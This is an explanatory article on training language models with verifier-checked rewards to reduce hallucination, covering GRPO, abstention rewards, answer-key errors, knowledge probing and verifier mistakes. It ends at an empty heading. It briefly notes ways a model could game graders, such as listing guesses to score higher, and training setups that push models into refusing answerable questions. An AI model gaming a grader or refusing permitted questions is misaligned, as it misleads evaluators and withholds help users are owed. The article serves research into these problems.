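# Fine-tuning a language model on checks of its replies against reference answers to reduce hallucination

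## What the loop does, step by step

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, give some false answers, such as invented dates, that read just like facts. Researchers call these errors hallucinations. One group of methods for reducing them uses fine-tuning, which means training a working model further on a narrower task. Here the task is to answer questions whose correct answers are already recorded. The model replies to the questions, a program compares each reply with the recorded answer, and a training algorithm adjusts the model to make replies that passed the check more likely. Then the cycle repeats. Depending on how developers score the replies, this training can reduce guessing or increase it.

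### Why models produce falsehoods about rare facts

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, describe hallucinations as confident, plausible falsehoods. For an earlier preprint, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the open-source model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, the model answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because the birthday is in autumn.

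The cause of hallucination lies in pretraining, when a model learns to predict the next word in a large body of text. Spelling and grammar follow patterns, so a model can get them right even in sentences that weren't in its training text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so if the text gives a person's birthday only once, or never, the model has little to go on except what dates look like.

Kalai and colleagues made this precise by relating two tasks, generating a valid statement and recognizing one. Any language model can serve as a recognizer: label a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Test that rule on a mixture, half valid statements and half random errors. Write err for the share of the model's own output that is false, and err_iiv for the share of the mixture that the rule mislabels ("iiv" stands for "is it valid").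 Then

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| is the number of valid statements and δ measures a mismatch between the model's probabilities and those of the training text. Pretraining tends to make δ small, and |V|/|E| is small for birthdays, since each person has 364 wrong dates. No rule can recognize a birthday that the training text never mentioned. So err_iiv is large, and false dates follow even if every sentence in the training text is true.

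For arbitrary facts like these, the bound simplifies, and the hallucination rate should be at least about the fraction of facts that appear exactly once in training. This fraction is used to estimate the share of facts never seen, a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of birthdays appear once, a pretrained model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. Capital cities appear many times in training, and models rarely get them wrong.

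Hallucination need not be permanent, because the bound concerns models fresh from pretraining. Kalai and colleagues give the simple counterexample of a question-answer database with a calculator, which outputs "I don't know" to everything else. OpenAI's *why language models hallucinate* also concludes that hallucinations are avoidable because models can abstain. Later training can therefore remove a wrong answer by replacing it with either a right answer or no answer.

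An abstention is a reply that declines to answer, such as "I don't know". In this setting, a hallucination is a wrong answer given where the model could have abstained, and the hallucination rate is the share of all questions answered wrongly. Coverage is the share of questions that the model attempts. If a model attempts 80 questions out of 100 and gets 50 right, its coverage is 80% and its hallucination rate is 30%. Its accuracy is 50% over all questions but 62.5% over attempted questions. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) uses the second measure, so accuracy figures from different papers may not be comparable.

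### One question, eight replies

*Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) uses the question "Where was Yo-Yo Ma born?" to show how pretraining can favor the less truthful model. A model that almost always produced "idk, probably Paris?" would almost always be right, but it would incur a heavy loss whenever the training text phrased the answer differently. A model that spread its probability over many phrasings and many places, including wrong ones such as Antarctica, would have a lower loss. The loop replaces the pretraining objective with one that depends on whether the answer is correct.

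Besides the model, the loop needs reference answers and a verifier. A reference answer is the answer recorded as true for a question, here "Paris"; the reference answers together make up the answer key. The verifier is a program, or sometimes a second language model, that compares a reply with the reference answer and returns a verdict. One turn of the loop runs as follows, with made-up replies.

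1. Sample. The model answers the question eight times. Because it draws each word at random according to its probabilities, the replies differ: "Paris", "Paris, France", "New York" three times, "Shanghai", "Taipei" and "Boston".
2. Compare. The verifier checks each reply against "Paris". It accepts two and rejects six. (A verifier that insisted on the exact string would wrongly reject "Paris, France".)
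3. Reward. A rule turns verdicts into numbers, in the simplest case 1 for an accepted reply and 0 for any other.
4. Update. The training algorithm changes the model's internal weights so that the accepted replies become more probable and the rejected ones less.
5. Sample again. The changed model answers the next questions, and on a later pass this one too, with its new probabilities.

In this version of the loop, the model never receives the reference answer as text to copy. Training makes "Paris" more likely only because the model had already produced it.

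### From rewards to an update

Step 4 needs a rule for how hard to push on each reply. A common choice is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It scores each reply against the other replies to the same question. For a group of G replies with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of reply i is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

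With two right replies and six wrong ones, the mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. The standard deviation is the square root of 0.25 × 0.75, about 0.433. Each right reply gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong reply gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58. The eight advantages sum to zero. Rewards of +1 and −1 would give the same advantages as 1 and 0, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation cancels any shift or rescaling. With only two reward levels, a harsher penalty for wrong answers therefore has no effect.

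Every token (word or word fragment) in a reply receives that reply's advantage. If a model reasons before it answers, a faulty step in a reply that ends correctly is therefore reinforced as much as the sound ones. To limit how far a single batch can move the model, the algorithm compares each token's new probability with its old one and clips the ratio to a narrow band around 1. It also subtracts a penalty that grows as the model drifts from a frozen earlier copy of itself. Groups are often larger than eight, and the *DeepSeekMath* experiments used 64 replies per question.

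If all eight replies are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the question provides no training signal. Gupta and Joshi (2026) note in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, that such groups are common even when the verifier is correct. Dividing by the standard deviation also gives extra weight to questions on which nearly all replies share a verdict, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out. For example, if one reply in eight is right, its advantage is +2.65 and each wrong reply's is −0.38. Some later variants drop the division.

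Both effects matter for rare facts. Consider a model that has no information about a birthday and picks dates evenly at random. Eight guesses include the right date about 2% of the time. In the other 98% of cases the group yields no update, and in the 2% the algorithm strongly reinforces a lucky guess. Neither outcome pushes the model toward "I don't know". For that, some samples have to abstain, and abstentions have to earn more than wrong answers. A reward of 1 for right answers and 0 for everything else fails the second condition. Whether samples abstain depends mostly on the prompt. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), a study of maths problems, asks the model to end with a number, or with "I don't know" if it is not sure.

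Some evidence suggests that reinforcement mainly redistributes probability among answers the model can already produce. In *DeepSeekMath*, training raised accuracy when the model's answer was the majority vote over several samples, but it did not raise the share of problems for which at least one sample was right. This is only weak evidence, because it comes from one 7-billion-parameter model on two mathematics benchmarks, but it fits the mechanism. A model's knowledge boundary separates the questions it can answer correctly at least sometimes from those it cannot. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) located this boundary by sampling 256 replies to each training question and marking the question as outside the model's knowledge if none was correct.

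### Answering from memory and answering with documents

Everything so far assumes that the model answers from memory, using what its weights retain of the training text. In the other common setting, retrieval-augmented generation, a search system first fetches documents and places them in the prompt. The loop hardly changes. *CalibraRL* (2026) defines a training item as a question with its documents and a set of acceptable reference answers, and sorts replies into correct, incorrect and abstaining.

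The verifier still compares the reply with the reference answer, not the documents. It therefore marks a reply wrong if it faithfully repeats a document's error, and right if it ignores the documents but happens to be correct. Researchers who study faithfulness to a text often distinguish intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the prompt, from extrinsic ones, which contradict the training data or the outside world. The loop penalizes either kind only when it leads to a wrong answer.

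Wei and colleagues tested both settings on CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions. The figures below are for Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, before and after GRPO training with rewards of +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. The abstention column is the share of questions left after subtracting right and wrong answers.

| Setting | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
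|---|---|---|---|
| Memory, before training | 40.1% | 44.5% | 15.4% |
| Memory, after training | 38.7% | 16.3% | 45.0% |
| Documents, before training | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Documents, after training | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

Before training, adding documents to the prompt raised right answers by almost nine points and barely changed wrong answers, so overall the gain came from fewer abstentions. This pattern does not hold for every model. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model of similar size from Alibaba, documents cut wrong answers from 48.1% to 38.4%. Training sharply reduced wrong answers both with and without documents. Without documents, right answers fell slightly and abstentions tripled, as one would expect if the loop cannot supply missing facts. With documents, which often contain the answer, right answers rose by nearly eight points and abstentions also increased.

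### Checks at the time of use

A system can also check replies when a user asks a question, without changing the model. Kalai and colleagues tried a simple version with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on the 4,326 short factual questions of the SimpleQA benchmark. The model answers each question twice, independently, then judges whether its two answers are consistent. The user gets the first answer if they are, and an abstention otherwise. This reduced the number of both wrong and right answers for all four models.

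A consistency check on a deployed model needs no answer key, so it works on questions that nobody has answered in advance. But it can only detect inconsistency, so a falsehood that the model produces twice passes. It also requires three model calls per question instead of one, for as long as the system is in service. The verifier in the training loop has the true answer and runs only during training. Tian and colleagues likewise note that, with their scoring method, one samples from the model in the normal way once training ends. But the training loop's success then depends on whether the learned behavior carries over to questions outside the answer key. A developer can use both methods.

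### Where the loop came from

Most of this method's short history concerns reasoning, not facts. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) had a model write out solutions to problems, kept those whose final answer matched the reference answer, fine-tuned on them and repeated the process. Problems the model never solved gave no training signal, so *STaR* also showed it the correct answer as a hint and had it reason backward. In 2023, Tian and colleagues turned to factual accuracy, training on pairs of replies in which the preferred one had the higher truthfulness score.

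*Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for training on rewards that come from a check instead of a learned model of human preference. It applied RLVR to mathematics and exact instruction-following. The 8-billion-parameter model improved from 84.3% to 87.6% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, but its scores on the factual benchmarks PopQA and TruthfulQA fell slightly. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) paired such rewards with GRPO, and Gupta and Joshi credit that work with popularizing the approach.

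On factual questions, the standard reward tends to amplify a model's confidence and make abstention less likely, according to *KARL* (2026). Several groups have since added a separate reward for "I don't know". *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) varied the size of that reward and found that moderate values cut wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. Wei and colleagues tried abstention rewards of −0.5, 0 and +0.5 on CRAG with documents. The rate of wrong answers was 26.9% at −0.5, 19.4% at 0 and 15.8% at +0.5, but raising the reward from 0 to +0.5 also increased abstentions from 24.0% to 33.7%.

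## Preparing the questions and reference answers

Every reward depends on a reference answer, so errors in the reference answers limit what training can achieve. The SimpleQA benchmark is a useful example because its makers published their rules for preparing it and a second team later corrected it. It is a test set, but most of the rules also apply to training questions.

### What makes a question usable

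For *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI's human annotators had to write questions that each had one indisputable answer. "Where did Barack and Michelle Obama meet?" fails this test because both "Chicago" and the name of a law firm are right, so annotators had to ask "which city" or "which company". For the same reason, they asked "what year" or "what date" instead of "when". Answers also had to be short enough to compare easily. About a third are dates and a quarter are people's names, and most of the rest are numbers, places and titles.

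The answer must not change over time, so a question about a television character's partner, for example, has to name the season. OpenAI did not let annotators just add "as of 2023" to a question, because it considered this contrived. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), a later set of factuality benchmarks, accepts questions that contain a date, such as who was US president in 1995.

The annotator who wrote a question also had to link to a web page supporting the answer, and a second annotator answered the question without seeing the first answer. OpenAI dropped the question if the two answers differed, or if the second annotator thought the answer was disputable or likely to change. The annotators' sources also had to come from at least two websites. This is only a partial safeguard, because two websites can copy the same mistake from a third.

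Annotators kept a question only if at least one of four replies from OpenAI's models was wrong. This rule suits a test better than a training set. In training, very hard questions often yield no update, because every reply in the group is wrong. The rule also raises the share of questions with wrong reference answers, because a model that answers such a question correctly is marked wrong.

### How SimpleQA was corrected

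To estimate the error rate in the data, OpenAI had a third annotator answer 1,000 randomly chosen questions. An automatic grader marked 56 of those answers wrong. Of these, 15 were the grader's mistakes and 13 were the annotator's, such as giving only a year when the question also asked for the month. The other 28 were due to faults in the data, so Wei, Nguyen and colleagues put the error rate at around 3%.

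Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, then reduced the set from 4,326 questions to 1,000 in the following steps.

| Step | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Keep one question per source page | 1,231 | 3,095 |
| Drop questions with nearly the same meaning | 224 | 2,871 |
| Drop questions with nearly the same wording | 207 | 2,664 |
| Drop questions whose source websites restrict AI companies' use of their pages | 809 | 1,855 |
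| Balance topics and types of answer | 637 | 1,218 |
| Drop ambiguous questions and conflicting non-numeric answers | 101 | 1,117 |
| Drop conflicting numeric answers | 44 | 1,073 |
| Add accepted ranges to numeric answers | 0 | 1,073 |
| Drop questions that all the leading models answered correctly | 73 | 1,000 |

Most removals were for reasons other than wrong answers. The first three steps reduced repetition, which would have given narrow kinds of fact extra weight in training. For example, 119 of the original questions asked when various Colombian municipalities were founded.

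Haas and colleagues removed only 145 questions for ambiguity or conflicting sources. That is 12% of the 1,218 questions left at that stage, four times OpenAI's estimate for the whole set. The two figures are compatible because earlier steps had favored questions that three leading models all answered wrongly, which tends to retain faulty ones, and because sources can conflict even when the reference answer is true.

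The original grader required numbers to match the reference answer to the last significant figure. Haas and colleagues kept exact matching for small counts but accepted a range for larger numbers, about 1% either way for medium-sized quantities and about 5% for very large ones. On the same 1,073 questions, this raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 56.5 to 58.4. The score combines accuracy over all questions with accuracy over attempted ones. But the ranges also let some inexact answers pass. For example, the reference answer for the number of UN Volunteers serving in 2019 is 8,282, and a reply of 8,333 is now marked correct. In training, a wide range would reward a model for stating a number it only roughly recalls as an exact figure.

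### Faults in the key and their repairs

A false reference answer is the simplest fault to repair. One arithmetic problem in the SVAMP benchmark mentions 14 bags of cookies and asks how many bags there are, but the reference answer is 2. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, corrected such answers and kept the questions. They gave each question to several leading models and inspected it if any model's answer differed from the reference answer. This saves a lot of labor, but it misses a false reference answer if all the models give it too.

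An incomplete key leaves out some right answers, so a check against it can reject correct replies. *What Does Your Short-Answer VQA Score Actually Measure?* (2026) used a language model to review replies that the official scoring had rejected on questions about images. The model accepted 28–48% of them on one benchmark and 21–32% on another. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that collected model answers marked as wrong, to use as deliberately false labels, and found that 16.4% were right. The key was incomplete for some of these, and for others the check did not recognize an equivalent form of the answer.

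The usual fix is to record more accepted forms of each answer. In *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020) counted an average of 13.7 accepted answers per question in TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and 1.2 in Natural Questions, a set of search-engine queries. Longer lists don't help if the question is too open-ended. Vendrow and colleagues removed 66, 86 and 41 questions from 250-question samples of three reading-comprehension sets, largely because nobody could list every acceptable reply.

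Other answers are correct when written but become outdated. The best solution is to specify the time in the question, as SimpleQA does. If that is impossible, developers have to recheck the answer before each training run or drop the question. Documents that exist in several versions cause a similar problem. An audit in *VersionRAG* (2025) found a question that didn't specify a version, although its reference answer covered only one.

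Ambiguous questions need to be rewritten or removed, since no single reference answer can be right. When OpenAI checked SimpleQA, it found a question about the distance between cities that didn't specify driving or flying. Another asked what year John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce was shown at an exhibition, but the car had been shown there twice. Vendrow and colleagues removed ambiguous questions instead of rewriting them, because many had no simple fix.

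### How often reference answers are wrong

Audits of carefully built factual sets find low error rates. *ListQA* (2026), which draws its questions from Wikipedia tables, reports faults in 8 of 481 audited reference answers, or 1.7% (95% confidence interval 0.8% to 3.2%). Most came from ambiguous wording rather than factual mistakes. The *VersionRAG* audit found 2 wrong answers in 120, also 1.7% (interval 0.5% to 5.9%). OpenAI reports a similar rate, 3%, for SimpleQA.

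These estimates are meaningful because the auditors sampled questions without first looking for disagreement. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), a corrected set of questions about long documents, instead examined questions on which one system's confident answer was marked wrong. This method finds errors efficiently but does not reveal the overall error rate.

A 3% error rate in the answer key matters more as models improve. GPT-4o answered 60.8% of SimpleQA questions wrongly in OpenAI's original tests, so errors in the key could explain at most about one in twenty of its failures. For a model that failed 6% of the questions, they could explain up to half. Vendrow and colleagues found that faulty questions or answers accounted for more than half of model failures on most of the 15 older benchmarks they checked. In training, these faults give the model wrong feedback on its replies.

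### Finding out what the model knows

Even with a correct answer key, developers don't know which questions a particular model can answer. They find out by knowledge-boundary probing, such as the 256-reply test from *TruthRL* described earlier. Wei and colleagues ran that test at a temperature of 0.6. Temperature controls how varied the replies are, and values below 1 favor the model's more probable words. Developers can use the resulting labels to, for example, make "I don't know" the training target for questions outside the model's knowledge.

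A probe can miss an answer that the model gives only rarely. If each reply is right with probability p, all K independent replies are wrong with probability (1 − p)^K. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *REIN*, turn this into an upper bound. After K wrong replies and no right ones, one can say with 95% confidence that

p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/K)

The bound is 17% for 16 samples, 4.6% for 64 and about 1.2% for 256. So even a large probe shows only that a right answer is rare under the chosen sampling settings, and the model may still contain the fact.

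Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, found direct evidence of this difference. They sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions from three open models. For 56% of the questions, every answer was wrong. They also trained a simple classifier to judge answers from the model's internal activations. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the true answer above every wrong candidate even though the model never produced the true answer. The loop can't reinforce such an answer any more than one the model doesn't know, because reinforcement needs a correct reply to reward.

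Probing can also count lucky guesses as knowledge. A model that guesses birthdays at random has about a 50% chance of being right at least once in 256 attempts, so the *TruthRL* rule would class about half of those birthdays as known. Gekhman and colleagues reduced this problem by choosing facts that are hard to guess, such as a person's spouse or a book's author. A developer could also require several correct replies instead of one, though that would exclude more facts that the model recalls only occasionally.

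### Why a fixed probe goes stale

A probe measures what the model can answer when it is sampled, but training then changes the model. In the *KARL* experiments, GRPO with a binary reward raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Natural Questions from 38.7% to 56.3%. The untrained model had abstained on only 6% of the questions, so most of the gain came from questions it had previously answered wrongly. A 256-sample probe might have found some of those right answers before training. But *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) reports that training on rare facts also enabled the model to recall common facts that researchers could not previously extract from it. In that case, labels made before training would teach the model to abstain on questions it has become able to answer.

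Wei and colleagues probed a model before training to label the questions it failed, then kept those labels fixed and rewarded the model for abstaining on those questions. They scored models by the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, averaged over four benchmarks with documents. Adding the labels to a binary reward raised the score from 4.5 to 11.7. Adding them to a three-way reward, which already gives abstentions a higher reward than wrong answers, lowered it from 25.6 to 23.2. The researchers attribute the drop to the fixed probe, which is plausible, but the comparison does not separate the effect of outdated labels from other causes.

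*KARL* and *REIN* instead estimate the boundary during training from the replies that GRPO samples anyway. If any reply in the group is right, the question counts as known for that update. This keeps the estimate current with little extra compute, but makes it coarse. Huang and colleagues use groups of 16, so a question the model answers correctly one time in ten would still count as unknown in about 19% of groups. Repeating a large probe between rounds of training would be more precise, but would take much more compute.

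### Why the set needs unanswerable questions

Probing finds questions that a particular model cannot answer, but some questions have no answer at all because they omit a necessary fact or assume something false. If every training question has an answer, training never penalizes the model for trying to answer questions that have none.

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) used four small open models and about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. They used OpenAI's o3-mini to make some problems unanswerable, for example by deleting a key number or making a condition vague. Every question came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model did not know the answer. A reply earned a reward of 1 if it was correct on an ordinary problem or "I don't know" on an unanswerable one, and 0 otherwise.

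Training only on ordinary problems made all four models refuse unanswerable questions less often, and the authors report that the drop could exceed 80%. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the refusal rate on unanswerable word problems fell from 30% to 8%. The researchers then repeated the training after replacing 10% of the problems with unanswerable versions. The table compares the two trained versions of each model on the same word problems and on SelfAware, a set of unanswerable factual questions such as where all aliens are located.

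| Model | Word problems: refusals without → with the 10% mix | SelfAware: refusals without → with the 10% mix |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% |

Including unanswerable problems in the training data usually lowered accuracy on answerable ones. Most changes were five percentage points or less, but two models lost eight to ten points on one set of competition problems. Larger shares of unanswerable problems helped the smallest model, whose refusal rate on unanswerable questions reached about 90% with a 30% share. With a 50% share, however, Llama's average accuracy on answerable problems was 25%, compared with 36% with none.

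The transfer from mathematics to SelfAware is the most encouraging result for factual training. But the study's answerable test questions were all mathematical, so a model that refused nearly every factual question would also have scored well on SelfAware. The reward counted "I don't know" as a failure on any solvable problem, however hard, so it taught models to spot defective questions rather than gaps in their own knowledge.

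The right share of unanswerable questions also depends on the setup. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) varied this share for models that use a search engine. In one setup the refusal rate rose to 52.2%, and in another the models kept answering unanswerable questions.

Unanswerable questions need checking as well. When two of the authors reviewed samples of the rewritten mathematics problems, they judged 86.93% of o3-mini's versions valid, compared with 66.78% of GPT-4o's. Even o3-mini's error rate of about 13% is far higher than in the factual sets above, and training rewards the model for giving up on any problem that is still solvable. Crude edits can also produce nonsense. Vendrow and colleagues found the question "What isn't the gender income inequality in Bahrain?" in a reading-comprehension set, where an annotator had changed "is" to "isn't". A model can learn to refuse questions with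 odd wording like this without learning to recognize missing information.

### Keeping training and test questions apart

Developers must keep some questions out of training to test whether it has changed the model's behavior on new questions. Splitting the questions at random is not enough, because paraphrases of test questions can end up in the training set. Lewis and colleagues examined three widely used question sets that had no exact duplicates between training and test questions. They found that 28–34% of the test questions had a paraphrase in the training set, and that 58–72% of the test answers also appeared there. For example, one test set included "who plays max voice in a goofy movie", and the matching training set included "who does max voice in a goofy movie".

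Overlap of this kind can greatly inflate results. Lewis and colleagues tested T5-11B, an 11-billion-parameter model trained to answer from memory, on Natural Questions. Its overall accuracy was 36.6%, but this average concealed large differences:

- 77.2% on questions with a paraphrase in the training set
- 22.2% on new questions whose answer appeared in the training set
- 9.4% on questions whose answer did not appear there

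T5-11B learned by copying reference answers, but the loop can also teach individual facts by reinforcing lucky guesses. If a test question paraphrases a training question, the model may then avoid a wrong answer because it memorized the right one, not because it better judges when to answer. Memorization may explain the *KARL* gain on Natural Questions, since the training and test questions came from the same dataset. But accuracy also rose from 55.8% to 66.0% on BioASQ, a biomedical dataset not used in training, so memorization is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

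To find paraphrases, Lewis and colleagues used software to search for training questions with the same answer as a test question or an overlapping one, then had annotators judge whether the questions matched. This method misses questions that test the same fact in reverse, such as "Who wrote this book?" and "Which book did this author write?", because their answers differ. It is safer to split the data by fact or by source page before writing the questions, so that all questions about one fact fall on the same side. An unanswerable problem should likewise stay on the same side as the original it was made from. *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* goes further and separates whole types of relation, so that the model is tested on a different type of fact from the one it was trained on.

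## Checking replies: matching rules and model graders

A verifier can make mistakes even when the reference answers are correct. It can accept a wrong reply (a false positive) or reject a right one (a false negative). How often it makes each mistake depends on the kind of verifier and how the model phrases its replies.

### Five replies to one question

A question in *SimpleQA Verified* asks how many kilometers long the Cape Town Cycle Tour was in 1989. The reference answer is 105 km, and Haas and colleagues accept anything from 103 to 107 km. The table shows how four kinds of verifier would treat five made-up replies. The model-grader column gives the verdicts that follow from the benchmark's grading instructions, which real graders sometimes depart from.

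| Reply | Exact match | Rules with a range | Model grader | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It was 104 kilometers long." | Wrong | Right | Right | Right |
| "110 km" | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| "I'm not certain, but I think it was 65 miles." | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Right |
| "Either 105 km or 110 km. I'm not sure which." | Wrong | Right | Not attempted | Right |
| "I don't know." | Wrong | Not attempted | Not attempted | Not attempted |

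Exact matching first normalizes the reply and the reference answer, usually by lowercasing them and removing punctuation, articles and extra spaces. It then accepts the reply only if the two strings are identical. "105 KM." would pass, but all five replies in the table fail. A GRPO group of these five replies would therefore yield no update.

A rule-based verifier looks for fixed phrases such as "I don't know", finds the answer within the reply, and checks it against a list of accepted forms or, for a number, an accepted range. This version takes the first number it finds and ignores the unit, so it accepts "104 kilometers" but rejects 65 miles, which is about 104.6 km. It also accepts the reply with two candidates, because 105 comes first. A rule that took the last number would reject that reply but accept the same candidates in the opposite order.

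How a grader extracts the answer from a reply can matter as much as how it compares that answer with the reference. *Grading the Grader* (2026) tested automatic graders on 153 results from an AI system for data analysis. Human reviewers had judged 72 of these correct. A strict grader marked 26% of those 72 as correct with one extraction method and 86% with another, and a more lenient grader marked 97% as correct. Developers can make extraction easier by requiring a fixed format. In the *TruthRL* experiments, Wei and colleagues told the model to put its final answer in a marked box, and to write "I don't know" there if it was uncertain.

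A model grader is a second language model that receives the question, the reference answer, the reply and grading instructions, and returns a verdict. It can convert miles to kilometers and recognize answers that share no words with the reference. For example, the grader in *TruthRL* accepted the answer "0" when the reference answer was that the singer Lizzo has never won the Grammy for Album of the Year, despite two nominations.

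The *SimpleQA Verified* instructions run to 1,124 words and include many graded examples. A hedged reply counts as right or wrong if it commits to an answer, so "I think it was 65 miles" is right and "I think it was 110 km" is wrong. A reply that names several candidates without choosing one counts as not attempted, so a model can't raise its score by listing guesses. If the question asks for the names of Barack Obama's children, a reply of just "Malia" is wrong, but a reply that gives Malia's name and expresses uncertainty about the other counts as not attempted.

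Model graders can also give the same reply different verdicts on different runs. Haas and colleagues graded each reply ten times at a high temperature and read the replies whose grades varied most. The difficult cases included approximate numbers, right answers with extra information, and replies claiming that the information does not exist. *The FACTS Leaderboard* averages three grades per reply and lets the grader return "unknown" when it cannot determine whether the reply matches the reference answer.

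Training also has to assign a reward to answers the grader marks "unknown", and treating them as wrong would be a mistake. Feng, Zhang and Chen (*When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, 2026) found that 79–89% of the answers their earlier graders marked "cannot judge" were correct.

A hybrid verifier runs the rules first and calls a model only when they reject a reply. This saves model calls and can correct the rules' false negatives, but not their false positives, because replies that the rules accept never go to the model. The hybrid in the table therefore rewards the reply with two candidates. Using exact matching as the first stage would avoid that error but require more model calls.

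### Why a factual verifier needs three verdicts

To let training reward abstentions more than wrong answers, a factual verifier has to sort replies into right, wrong and not attempted. A check separate from the grader can identify the abstentions. The grader in *TruthRL* returns only 1 or 0, so it needs such a check, which can be as simple as looking for "I don't know" in the boxed answer.

Three verdicts allow six kinds of error. The table gives an example of each.

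| Reply is actually | Verdict: right | Verdict: wrong | Verdict: not attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | No error | Rejects 65 miles because the reference is in kilometers | Mistakes a hedged answer for a refusal |
| Wrong | Accepts a number just outside the true range | No error | Mistakes irrelevant text for an abstention |
| Not attempted | Accepts a list of guesses | Treats "I don't know" as a failed match | No error |

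If abstentions score higher than wrong answers, a wrong reply graded as "not attempted" scores too high. *KoSimpleQA* (2025), a Korean factuality benchmark, found that the SimpleQA grader too often gave this grade to false refusals, irrelevant answers and garbled text, and added counterexamples to the grading instructions. Grading an honest "I don't know" as wrong removes the incentive to abstain, and grading a hedged but correct answer as a refusal discourages the model from expressing doubt.

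### Audits of mathematics verifiers

The largest audits of matching rules are in mathematics, where researchers can create test cases automatically. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that preserve their meaning, such as adding a period or changing the form of a fraction. If a rule rejects one of these rewrites, that is a false negative, so nobody has to label the replies by hand. Xin also made changes that alter the meaning, to test for false positives. The audit collected 307,420 verdicts.

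The four configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the equivalent rewrites within their intended scope. The two lowest rates, 53.8% and 79.9%, came from two settings of the same library, Math-Verify. The two settings disagreed on 49.9% of cases. Most failures had little to do with mathematics. With Math-Verify's default setting, whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0% of them. For example, one expression passed on its own but failed when followed by a period.

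Another verifier accepted 87.3% of the equivalent rewrites and rejected none. It crashed or otherwise returned no verdict on the rest. Such failures need a different fix from faulty comparisons, but a training program that records a crash as a wrong answer would hide the difference.

The same verifier had a more serious problem with large numbers. It accepted any number within 0.01% of the reference answer, so it accepted answers that were off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or more. A factual verifier needs to match years and identification numbers exactly, because a percentage tolerance can cause similar mistakes at smaller values. A tolerance of 1% suits the length of a river, but for the year 1969 it would accept anything from 1950 to 1988.

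Xin did no training, and models do not produce all these rewrites equally often. The percentages therefore show which formats a verifier can handle, not how often it would reject a correct reply during training.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, instead examined replies that a model had produced. They sampled four replies to each problem in a collection of more than 250,000 mathematics problems and checked them with Prime Verifier, a common rule-based program. It rejected about 226,000 replies that had followed the required format. Two language models then reviewed the rejected replies and agreed that 87,000 of them (38.5%) were right. When the researchers checked 200 of these by hand, all but one were right. The most common cause of the wrong rejections was a difference in language, such as words in an answer where the reference had only symbols.

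The 38.5% is the share of rejected replies that were correct, which can be much higher than the share of correct replies that the verifier rejects. Suppose a model gets 800 of 1,000 replies right, and the verifier rejects 15% of the correct replies and accepts 3% of the wrong ones. It then rejects 120 correct replies and 194 wrong ones, so 38% of its rejections are mistakes. This share can be high simply because the model is usually right.

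To reduce these errors, Xu and colleagues trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters to review the rule's rejections. They used the rule and the model together as the verifier in GRPO training on 5,000 problems selected because they had produced false negatives. Using this hybrid instead of the rule alone raised average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks from 51.82% to 54.46% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 57.17% to 59.97% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. It added only 6% to the training overhead.

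Much of the improvement came from a benchmark that Xu and colleagues built from problems with hard-to-check answers. On the other three benchmarks, the average gain was about 0.2 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 1.6 points for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Gupta and Joshi point out that the backup model's false-positive rate is also missing. They describe another verifier, xVerify, that classified answers far more accurately than Math-Verify but improved training results by only 0.8 points. All these training gains are for mathematics and may not carry over to factual questions.

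### Error rates on factual answers

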